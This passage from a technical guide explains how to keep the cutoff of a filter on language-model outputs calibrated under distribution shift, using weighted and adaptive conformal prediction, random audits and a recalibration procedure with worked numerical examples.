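| Ordinary for all inputs | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| Cautious for unknown inputs only | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Cautious for all inputs | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

Sorting inputs into known and unknown made almost no difference, partly because the cautious cutoff was often no stricter than the ordinary one. Using the cautious cutoff for all inputs worked better, especially with the larger model, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

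Switching after an alarm helped in most cases. On the MMLU exam questions, it reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the target from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On one set of customer requests, switching raised the small model's share from 20% to 38%, and the remaining answers were fewer but no more reliable.

The study also shows why a developer should track how often a model makes each decision (for a filter, the block rate) as well as look at single inputs. When Saeed and colleagues changed only how often each option was correct, monitors based on the model's confidence or on unusual inputs detected the change in at most 1% of streams, because each input still looked normal. A test that counted how often the model chose each option detected it in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs.

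After training the models on new kinds of data, Saeed and colleagues certified a new cutoff for each kind on 160 labelled items. The small model then answered 64.5% of its original kind of input with an error rate of 11.6%, above the target. On financial news it answered only 1.2% of inputs and got 2 of those 5 answers wrong (40%). They call certification on so few items fragile.

### Reweighting the old labels

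If the mix of inputs has changed but the correct label for a given text has not, the developer can keep the old labels and change how much each one counts. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) develops this method for prediction intervals, and it can also be used for a filter.

The developer starts with n unacceptable calibration outputs with scores r₁ to r_n. Each gets a weight w_i, the density of such inputs in the new traffic divided by their density in the old traffic. (An input here is everything the scorer reads, including both the prompt and the output.) An input that is three times as common as before has a weight of 3. The filter accepts a new output with score r_new and weight w_new only if

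(w_new + total weight of calibration outputs with r_i ≥ r_new) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration outputs) ≤ α.

When all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. The rule uses only unacceptable outputs, but its weights can be ratios for all traffic because restricting the data to unacceptable outputs multiplies every ratio by the same constant, which cancels in the fraction.

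For example, suppose that legal prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic and nothing else changes. Legal outputs get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and all others get 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The calibration set has 50 unacceptable legal outputs and 449 others, with a total weight of about 499. With α = 1%, the numerator can be at most about 5. A new legal output adds 3 to the numerator, so it passes only if no legal calibration output and at most two others score at least as high. Under the old rule, it could pass with up to four calibration outputs of any kind scoring at least as high.

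Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings. Intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. With the correct weights the figure returned to 90.8%. It varied more from trial to trial, because unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

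(Σw_i)² / Σw_i²,

which is about 345 for the 499 outputs in the example.

The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A developer would have to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its predicted odds into density ratios. This needs no new labels, but it is difficult for long texts, where small errors can produce enormous ratios. Weighting broad groups such as "legal" and "other" is more reliable, but it corrects only for changes in each group's share, not for changes within a group. If legal users begin to ask about a new law, reweighting can't help because no old output resembles the new ones.

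The method also fails if the standard of acceptability changes, because the same text then gets a different label. A change in the base rate alone needs no correction here. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weights for a shift in the frequency of labels, but every output in this calibration set is labeled "unacceptable", so they would all get the same weight and the filter's decisions wouldn't change.

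### Moving the cutoff after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the attempt to model the change and adjusted the method after each observed result. The developer keeps a working limit α_t, which starts at the target α, and uses it in the conformal rule to set the current cutoff. For a filter, each step t is one unacceptable output. If the filter let it through, err_t is 1, and if the filter blocked it, err_t is 0. The update is

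α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working limit and so raises the cutoff, and a correct block raises the limit slightly.

With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, one miss reduces the working limit from 1% to 0.505%, and it takes 99 correct blocks to return to 1%. Three misses in a row make the limit negative. The filter then blocks everything until about 97 more unacceptable outputs have arrived. Gibbs and Candès used this γ with a target of 10%, and a developer with a target of 1% would probably want a smaller one, which would make the cutoff more stable but slower to react.

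The method has a guarantee whatever happens to the data. Adding up T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses).

The working limit can't fall below −γ, because once it is negative the filter blocks everything and there are no more misses. The number of misses is therefore at most

Tα + (α₁ + γ)/γ,

which is 1% of T plus 3 in the example. Gibbs and Candès state a bound that also covers the opposite error, in which the filter is too strict. With these values, it keeps the average miss rate within 199/T of the target, so the average is certain to be within one percentage point only after 19,900 unacceptable outputs.

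This guarantee limits only the average over a long period, not the average for any one day or group of users. Out of 10,000 unacceptable outputs, the filter may let through up to 103, and all 103 could be answers to legal questions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as a weaker one for cases where the shift is unknown and possibly large. The filter can also meet the guarantee by blocking almost everything for a while, as the example shows.

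Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, a version with a fixed limit missed far more often than intended during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target over two-year periods. Their main comparison covers four companies, chosen from 12 because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12. Share prices are published every day, whereas no similar record shows whether a chatbot's answers were acceptable.

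### What happens when reviewers see only some outputs

The update goes wrong if some results are more likely to be reported than others. If a bank learns about mistakes only from customers who complain about bad answers, it records misses but never correct blocks, so the working limit falls with every report until the filter blocks everything. If the bank reviews only blocked answers, it never records a miss. With the settings above, every 200 confirmed blocks then raise the working limit by one percentage point, and the filter becomes more lenient however many bad answers get through.

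A fixed cutoff has the same problem if people review only the accepted drafts or only the blocked ones. In the bank's first 100 drafts, the filter accepted 66, of which 2 were bad. Reviewing all 66 would show that 3% of accepted drafts were bad, but not whether the filter had blocked 18 bad drafts or none. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad drafts that the filter accepts, would be 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. Reviewing only the 34 blocked drafts would reveal the 16 good ones, but not the 2 bad ones that customers received.

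Most methods that adapt to arbitrary changes assume complete feedback, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) allows for missing feedback, but the chance of receiving feedback must not depend on the result. Complaints don't meet that condition, because customers complain only about bad answers.

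*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) replaces incidental feedback with deliberate requests for labels. Over T outputs, its method requests labels for a fraction T^(−1/3) on average, and its shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate, up to a constant. For a million outputs, this means about 10,000 labels and a shortfall of roughly one percentage point, which might be acceptable for a 10% limit but is too imprecise for a 1% limit.

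Random audits provide such labels. The developer stores blocked outputs as well as accepted ones, picks some of each at random and has people label them. The audit rate can differ between score ranges as long as the developer records it and weights the labels to match, so that an output audited at a rate of 1 in 100 counts as 100 outputs. Here is an example for a month with 100,000 outputs.

| Outputs | Number | Audited | Found unacceptable | Estimated total unacceptable |
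|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, well above the cutoff | 80,000 | 800 | 1 | 100 |
| Accepted, near the cutoff | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 120 |
| Blocked | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 6,000 |

An estimated 6,220 of the 100,000 outputs were unacceptable, a base rate of 6.2%. The filter let through 220 of them, so a is about 3.5%. It blocked 4,000 of the 93,780 acceptable outputs, so f is about 4.3%.

Labeling only outputs near the cutoff, where the filter is least certain, would have missed nearly half of the bad answers that users received. New kinds of failure may well be among the bad answers that the scorer rates highly. Sandoval and Topcu found that their classifiers usually gave confident "safe" verdicts to the unsafe items they missed. The top row also has the least certain estimate. One bad output in 800 is compatible with anything from 3 to about 555 in the whole 80,000, so the false acceptance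 rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 10%.

### A procedure for resetting the cutoff

Before launch, the developer should save the scores of a fixed labelled set and the usual block rate for each kind of prompt, to use in later recalibration. The following events should then trigger a check.

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| Scores on the fixed set change | Compare the order of old and new scores |
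| Developer replaces the language model | Label a random sample of its outputs before release |
| Standard of acceptability changes | Relabel the calibration set |
| Block rate or mix of prompts changes | Audit accepted and blocked outputs |
| Audit finds too many bad outputs | Switch to the fallback cutoff and enlarge the audit |
| Three months pass without another trigger | Run a full audit |

The last trigger is necessary because a new kind of output can appear without setting off an alarm, as happened in two of Sandoval and Topcu's sequences, and only labels can show whether that output is harmful. The right interval depends on how quickly the traffic changes and how much harm a bad answer does, so three months is only a starting point.

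Alarm levels should allow for ordinary variation in the block rate. With 1,000 outputs a day and a usual block rate of 5.9%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. An alarm at 8.2%, three standard deviations above the usual rate, would detect a rise to 14.4% within a day. Real traffic also varies between weekdays and weekends, so past data are a better guide than this calculation. Using more monitors produces more false alarms. If seven independent monitors each give a false alarm in 5% of weeks, there will be at least one false alarm in 30% of weeks.

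An audit to check whether a 1% false acceptance rate has risen to 3% needs about 99 randomly chosen unacceptable outputs. If the rate is 3%, there is a 95% chance that the filter accepts at least one of them. The chance is still 63% if the rate is 1%, so one accepted output doesn't prove that the rate has risen, but it is a reason to label more. Setting a new cutoff with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is at most 1% takes 299 new unacceptable outputs. Finding that many takes about 3,000 labels if 10% of outputs are unacceptable, or 30,000 if 1% are.

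Auditing different score ranges at different rates can reduce this cost. The weighted conformal rule applies directly, and the weights are known exactly because the developer chose the audit rates. An output audited at a rate of 1 in 50 has a weight of 50. The guarantee then holds on average over possible audits, not with 95% confidence.

But the audit rates can't be too low. In the example above, an output well above the cutoff has a weight of 100, which is 1.6% of the total. The rule with a 1% limit would therefore reject every output. The developer would have to audit at least 1 in 62 of the high-scoring outputs, or about 1,290 instead of 800, before the rule could accept any of them.

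Labelling takes days or weeks, so the filter needs a fallback cutoff in the meantime. The developer has to certify this cutoff in advance, preferably on data that differ from ordinary traffic, and measure how many good answers it blocks. Saeed and colleagues' results suggest applying it to all inputs during an alarm rather than trying to pick out the unfamiliar ones. A stricter cutoff won't help with kinds of prompt where bad outputs get the highest scores, so for those the system should decline to answer or send the drafts to a person. A fallback cutoff is also useless if the scorer has changed, because the old number has no fixed meaning on the new scale. The safest fallback then is the previous version of the scorer, if the developer can still run it.

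Once the labels arrive, the developer chooses the new cutoff using a rule fixed beforehand, records the date and the versions of the language model and scorer, and saves new reference values for the monitors. The developer should include traffic from the alarm period in those values only after people have labelled a sample of it. Otherwise the monitors may treat a new kind of harmful output as normal.
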